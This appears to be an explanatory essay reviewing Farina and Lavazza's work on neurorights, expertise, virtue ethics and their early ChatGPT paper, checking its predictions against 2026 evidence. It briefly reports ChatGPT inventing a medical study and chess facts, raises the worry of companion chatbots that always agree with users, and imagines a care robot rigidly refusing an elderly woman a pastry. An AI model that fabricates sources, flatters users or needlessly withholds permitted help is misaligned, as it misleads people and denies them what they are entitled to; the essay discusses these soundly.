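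They argue that the imagined union supports the extended mind thesis and would make extended minds more widespread and transformative. It offers practical benefits but also endangers mental integrity and brain privacy. As a safeguard, they propose neurorights, which would protect a person's brain and mental life from intrusion or manipulation.

The scenario gives the thesis only limited support. A machine fully integrated with the brain, like the imaginary Tetris implant, is arguably part of the organism, so a supporter of the embedded view could count its work as thinking. The dispute was about notebooks and tablets, which such a machine no longer resembles.

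Ienca and Andorno had already proposed four neurorights in *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (2017): cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. They thought existing human rights might not be enough once technology could manipulate the brain and collect information from it.

The extended mind makes such rights harder to define, as Lavazza had noticed before writing *The ‘NeuroGate’*. Inglese and Lavazza (2021), in *What Should We Do With People Who Cannot or Do Not Want...*, presented it as a challenge to the whole scheme, because a right that protects the mind needs a boundary, and the line between person and machine may be hard to draw. They added that some people, the transhumanists and posthumanists, want to merge with machines and reject the protection. Farina and Lavazza drew on transhumanist and posthumanist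 ideas a year later to support the extended mind, though the same ideas create difficulties for neurorights.

Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2024) argue in *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* that if minds extend, the right to mental integrity covers far more than the brain, and neurotechnology is no longer a uniquely serious threat to it. A company that changed the software on Dana's tablet without asking her might violate the same right as someone who tampered with an implant. This gives Dana more protection, but it weakens the case for neurorights, which were meant to be special rights against brain technology.

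One way out is to protect the mind in layers, with stronger protection for the part inside the organism when an attached device is manipulating its user. This seems sensible, because if Dana's organiser began steering her towards a sponsor's products, she would need protection from it, and it would be odd to defend the organiser as part of her mind. But the layers bring back the boundary between the organism and its tools and give it moral weight, as the embedded view would have done from the start. Farina and Lavazza could accept this and still say that the mind extends, but they would have to give up the claim that the extended view is the better guide to protecting people.

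The concerns do not depend on any one moral theory. In *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, Clowes, Smart and Heersmink discuss mental privacy, manipulation and agency, and consider the subject in terms of consequences, duties and virtues.

In 2026 *Neuroethics* published a paper on 6G, the planned successor to today's mobile networks, and embodied AI, which acts through robots and other physical devices. A person whose aid runs over a network depends on a company that can change the service or switch it off for thousands of users at once, whereas Otto owned his notebook and could keep it in his pocket. An extended-mind theorist could say that an outage removes part of each user's mind, while an embedded theorist could say that it leaves them without help they need. Either way, users would want protections such as an offline backup and a legal right to continued service.

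## Expertise, virtue and ChatGPT

During the Covid-19 pandemic, Farina and Lavazza wrote a series of papers about scientific experts and how far the public should defer to them. In 2022 they turned to the ethics of automation. At the end of that year, about three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, they submitted a paper about it.

### Experts and public values

In *Experts, naturalism, and democracy*, Lavazza and Farina (2021) trace the authority of experts to scientific naturalism, which in its strong form holds that science is the only genuine source of knowledge. Citizens also have religious, bioethical and cultural values that don't come from science. When expert advice overrides these values, people may resist it or stop trusting experts altogether. Lavazza and Farina argue that a democratic state should in some cases give such values "full citizenship". They propose a "liberal naturalism",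 which still relies on scientific recommendations but doesn't exclude other forms of knowledge from the start. They also want public deliberation to play a part in decisions, alongside expert judgement.

In a second paper, *The Virtues Needed by Experts in Action*, Lavazza and Farina (2021) take their examples from the pandemic. They discuss the rules that American states drew up for rationing intensive care. Of the 36 states that had made their criteria known, about a dozen listed intellectual capacity among the conditions that could count against a patient. Alabama's guidelines described people with severe or profound intellectual disability as "unlikely candidates for ventilator support". Doctors, or lawmakers advised by doctors, wrote these rules, and people generally assume such rules are neutral and efficient. The authorities changed the states' rules after protests.

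The other main example is the British government's policy in early 2020 of letting the virus spread until most people had antibodies. It supports the argument less well. Lavazza and Farina themselves say that most scholars doubted the policy could work, so better science might have been enough to prevent the mistake. In Alabama, however, medical data could not have settled how much weight to give to a disability, so the doctors who thought they were only following the evidence had made a moral choice.

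Lavazza and Farina want experts to have certain virtues as well as knowledge. Intellectual humility would help them notice where their competence ends, and courage would help them contradict a government. They also need epistemic justice, which here means giving a fair hearing to people others tend not to believe, such as patients with learning disabilities. Above all, they need practical wisdom (Aristotle's *phronesis*), the ability to see what matters most in a particular situation.

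A wise doctor would probably have written better guidelines than Alabama's. But wise doctors can disagree about who should get the last ventilator, and the patients haven't chosen any of them to decide. Public deliberation, which the paper on democracy recommends, addresses this worry better than good character does. But neither deliberation nor liberal naturalism settles which values should take priority when citizens disagree. Farina and Lavazza continued the work on expertise in two edited books in 2024, including the one with Pritchard.

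### Automation and the good life

In *AI and society*, Farina, Zhdanov and colleagues (2022) apply virtue ethics to AI, starting from good character and human flourishing. Petr Zhdanov was Farina's colleague at Innopolis, and the other authors were Lavazza and Artur Karimov of Kazan Federal University.

Farina and colleagues begin with puzzle driven development, a method from Farina's software research. A programmer who can't finish a job leaves a "puzzle" in the code where work remains, and each puzzle becomes a new task. Machine learning can then rank and assign the tasks, which takes over part of a project manager's job. Farina and colleagues accept that this could reduce stress and give programmers more balanced lives. But they worry that a society built on such software could never give it up. Updating and repairing the system would also have to be automatic, and the pressure to keep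 everything running would continue even if many people lost their jobs as a result.

They also doubt that greater wealth would make up for this. They think people still have needs from their evolutionary past, such as company, time in nature and physical effort with a visible purpose. If machines took over work, friendship, justice and medicine, people might be better off materially and still suffer what they call "an epidemic of sadness, depression, and mental illness". Their central argument is that designers and governments should judge AI by whether it helps people to flourish, and that efficiency is a poor measure.

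To argue that virtue ethics is the right guide, Farina and colleagues imagine a robot assistant looking after an elderly woman with mild diabetes. She generally shouldn't eat sweets, but an occasional pastry won't harm her and may comfort her if she is depressed. They think a robot that followed duties would refuse her the pastry, and so would one that aimed at the best result for her health. A robot designed in the spirit of virtue ethics could allow a few pastries a month, change the number as her health and mood changed, and consult her doctor before going any further.

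The example favours virtue ethics less than they suggest. Comfort is a consequence, so a robot that counted all the consequences would give her the pastry too, and they concede that the other theories may be able to include it. A robot that adjusts her allowance to her health and mood is, if anything, weighing outcomes. The example does support flexibility, as does their example of a vending machine that will not sell water to a thirsty customer who is a penny short.

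Their better example is a person who simulates rape with a robot. Nobody suffers, and the robot has no rights, so it is difficult to explain what is wrong in terms of consequences or duties. A virtue ethicist can say that this person is practising a vice. Other theories can help too, since Kant argued that cruelty to animals makes people harder towards one another, but virtue ethics explains the wrong more directly.

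It also requires less of the machine. Farina and colleagues report the criticism that present robots lack the motives and practical wisdom that real virtue requires, and they defend the weaker aim of building robots that help their users become more virtuous. They draw on the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who lists twelve "technomoral" virtues, including honesty, self-control and empathy, and holds that people acquire them through practice. A designer who accepts this has to consider what habits a product will encourage.

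A human friend comforts, corrects and sometimes argues, and can usually tell which is needed. Farina and colleagues thought that a robot companion would keep to one style unless somebody reprogrammed it. ChatGPT appeared four months after the journal accepted their paper, and chatbots now change their manner whenever a user asks. This refutes the technical claim but may make the moral worry more serious, because people can now easily have a companion that always agrees with them, and they may come to prefer it to a friend who tells them when they are wrong.

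### ChatGPT in its first months

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Farina and Lavazza responded early, submitting *ChatGPT in society* (2023) on 23 December. They revised it to cover the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, and it was published that June. It is a short perspective article with no experiment of its own, and they call it "preliminary and certainly partial". They say they have no "preconceived pessimism" about tools like ChatGPT, though they spend most of the article on the risks.

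Farina and Lavazza's ChatGPT paper cites the 2021 paper on experts and democracy and the 2022 paper on virtue ethics, but nothing on the extended mind. The virtue ethics paper did cite their work on the extended mind, in a remark that interaction between humans and machines carries limited risks compared with replacing people in their dealings with one another. Farina and Lavazza treat a student who gets the chatbot to write an essay as a problem for teachers, and don't ask whether the chatbot could have become part of the student's mind.

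They are most worried that ChatGPT has no reliable way to check whether what it writes is true. They borrow an example from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. When a man named Shawn Oakley asked ChatGPT to write about vaccines in the style of disinformation, it cited a nonexistent study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that had supposedly found the Covid-19 vaccine worked in only about 2 people out of 100. Oakley had asked for disinformation, so this is evidence about deliberate misuse. But when one of the authors asked in good faith for Garry Kasparov's best game of chess, the answer also included invented facts and left out important ones.

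Farina and Lavazza add that easily produced text can make an opinion that few people hold look like the majority view. False or biased text may then accumulate on the web and become training data for later models, which would repeat it. They also cite Keita Kurita and colleagues, who found in 2019 that BERT, an earlier language model, was much more likely to predict male pronouns in contexts related to careers, skills and salaries. An employer who used such a model to screen applicants could favour men as a result. Farina and Lavazza suggest, among other remedies, that users voluntarily agree to avoid biased tools, but this would not help the applicants, who have no say in which software the employer uses.

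They describe the early ChatGPT as "mildly progressive", closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans on issues such as abortion, although officially it took no political positions. They worry that if nearly everyone used the same model, its owners would have great power to persuade, and readers could not correct it as they can correct Wikipedia. In a section on security, they warn that the chatbot could help criminals who lack technical skill, and they call for independent international bodies to examine models for weaknesses.

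The immediate problem for education was that plagiarism detectors missed ChatGPT's essays, because the text was new. Some optimists welcomed the end of the essay and hoped that schools would test critical thinking instead. Farina and Lavazza reply that teachers still need evidence that students have learned the material, because creativity depends on that knowledge. They don't expect much from technical solutions, because users can fool detection software by adding a few phrases of their own and companies have little reason to watermark their models' text.

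The point closest to their earlier work is what they call the "expertise effect", in which readers may mistake an oversimplified answer for proper science because ChatGPT writes in a competent tone. In 2021 they attributed some of the hostility to experts to the belief that anyone can now get specialist knowledge from digital media, and a fluent chatbot makes that belief easier to hold. They recommend stressing how complex and provisional scientific theories are, and keeping human experts involved. The advice is sensible, though it demands a lot of readers who went to the chatbot for a quick answer. They also mention that science could benefit, because a program that works in many languages could help researchers who find it hard to publish in English.

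Stahl and Eke (2023), in *The ethics of ChatGPT*, discussed many of the same topics three months later and more methodically. They combined three established methods for assessing new technologies and worked through a list of 93 possible issues, some of which overlapped. One of their main concerns was environmental impact, which Farina and Lavazza do not discuss. Stahl and Eke also complained that most writing on the subject was ad hoc. This is a fair description of Farina and Lavazza's paper, which moves from topic to topic without ranking the risks or estimating their likelihood.

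The paper's most unusual argument is about free speech. Farina and Lavazza deny that language models are conscious or understand meaning, and conclude that they have no moral status. This removes one reason for protecting their speech, which is that people have a right to express their own thoughts. But another reason for protecting speech is that knowledge is spread throughout society, and any contribution may help others to understand something or decide better. A model's output can contribute in this way even if it doesn't express anyone's thoughts, so Farina and Lavazza expect that courts may soon hear cases defending a model's right to free speech.

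Their second reason is good, but it supports a right for readers, not for the model. If a government removed books from a library, readers would lose something, and we can say so without claiming that the books have rights. The reason also has limits, which Farina and Lavazza's own warnings help to identify. Ten thousand comments generated to fake a majority do not add to what society knows, so a law against them would take nothing from readers.

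### The claims after three years

Three of the paper's claims are specific enough to compare with evidence from 2026. The first is about jobs. Farina and Lavazza expected companies to automate much routine writing, such as reports and internal circulars, and to make many administrative staff redundant. They thought newsrooms, telephone services and programmers might suffer too, and that the balance between jobs lost and jobs created would be "strongly negative".

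*The Labor Market Impact of Generative AI* (Carbonara and Santarelli, 2025) surveyed the research and found the evidence inconclusive and highly varied. Newer studies are clearer about young workers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total employment.

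So far, the prediction looks too gloomy about overall employment. Farina and Lavazza were right that office work was vulnerable, but they were thinking of people losing their jobs, whereas the harm seems to fall mainly on people who have not been hired yet. It could still spread, since leaving junior posts unfilled today may mean fewer experienced workers later.

Their second claim has fared worse. They wrote that models work with statistical associations, not meanings, and so "appear unable to produce fully original contents". They thought models might achieve some creativity with a person to guide them, mostly by recombining existing work. The evidence available at the time fitted this. In an experiment they describe, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues trained GPT-3 further on the works of Daniel Dennett, put ten questions to both Dennett and the model, and asked 425 people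 to pick out Dennett's answer from five. Even experts on Dennett were right only 51 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The result was impressive, but the model was imitating an existing philosopher.

In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published an algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The algorithm makes no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Whether such an algorithm existed had been an open question for decades. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify the result.

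If the model's proof isn't fully original because it recombines ideas from earlier papers, then hardly any human work is, since human mathematicians also build on earlier papers. The mistake was to infer what a model could produce from a view about what it understands. Farina and Lavazza may still be right that models grasp no meanings and have no moral status, because an original proof doesn't show that the model was conscious.

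Third, they said that companies should publish at least some of the general criteria that guide a model's answers or the choice of its training material. The largest companies have since partly done this. In *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic published the document it uses in training its general-access models, with explanations of why Claude should behave in certain ways. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI used five values to reorganise its public description of how its models should behave.

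These documents satisfy the first half of the request. Readers who suspect that a chatbot leans one way politically can now look up what its maker intended. The documents don't show which texts the model learned from or how closely its answers follow the stated aims. Publication also doesn't resolve the worry about concentrated power, because the company still chooses the values itself.

### From warnings to policy

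Farina co-wrote *Ethical considerations and policy interventions concerning the impact of generative AI tools* (Lavazza, 2024), a perspective article on the economic benefits and social dangers of systems such as ChatGPT. The article, which appeared in print in 2025, makes two policy proposals to preserve social equality and to ensure transparency and pluralism. It also offers virtue ethics as a framework for further measures.

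Farina and Lavazza had already sketched a policy for transparency and pluralism in the ChatGPT paper. Companies would disclose some of their criteria, and states or international organisations would fund only open models that met standards of transparency and fairness. People could then choose among models with different outlooks, and researchers could inspect them. But just before making this proposal, they had predicted that many governments would want to use this technology to shape opinion on sensitive issues. A ministry that pays for a model may expect its answers to reflect the ministry's views. Public money would help pluralism only if it went to several independent developers and the government had no say in the models' answers.

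Equality raises a different problem, because a policy has to reach the people who are losing out. Evidence from France and the United States suggests that many of them are young and may have missed out on a job because of AI, rather than lost one they already held. Redundancy pay would not reach them, and retraining for displaced staff would miss most of them. Subsidies for first jobs or apprenticeships would reach more of them, but some of the money would go to employers who would have hired anyway. Some workers in the AI industry are also losing out. The ChatGPT paper describes workers in Africa who labelled violent and abusive text for OpenAI's contractors at about $2 an hour, and it calls for more attention to their rights and mental health. A policy confined to the countries where people use the chatbots would not reach these workers.

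Virtue ethics gives a reason to prefer a subsidised apprenticeship to a cash payment of the same value for people whom AI has shut out of work. If work matters because it gives people purpose and company, as Farina and colleagues believe, then an income would meet only part of their need. But the theory does not specify how much a government should spend on the apprenticeship or what it should cut to pay for it, and people who agree that flourishing is the goal will still disagree about both.

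AI companies have unexpectedly used this approach in designing the models themselves. OpenAI retired much of its detailed guidance on style in October 2026 because, it said, more capable models need judgement in situations that instructions don't cover. Anthropic likewise replaced a list of separate principles with reasons. Neither change is evidence of Farina's influence, but both are steps towards the flexible robot with the pastries. Both companies also kept some firm limits. Anthropic wants Claude to put human oversight before its own ethical judgement when the two conflict, because a model's values may be flawed in ways that nobody has noticed.
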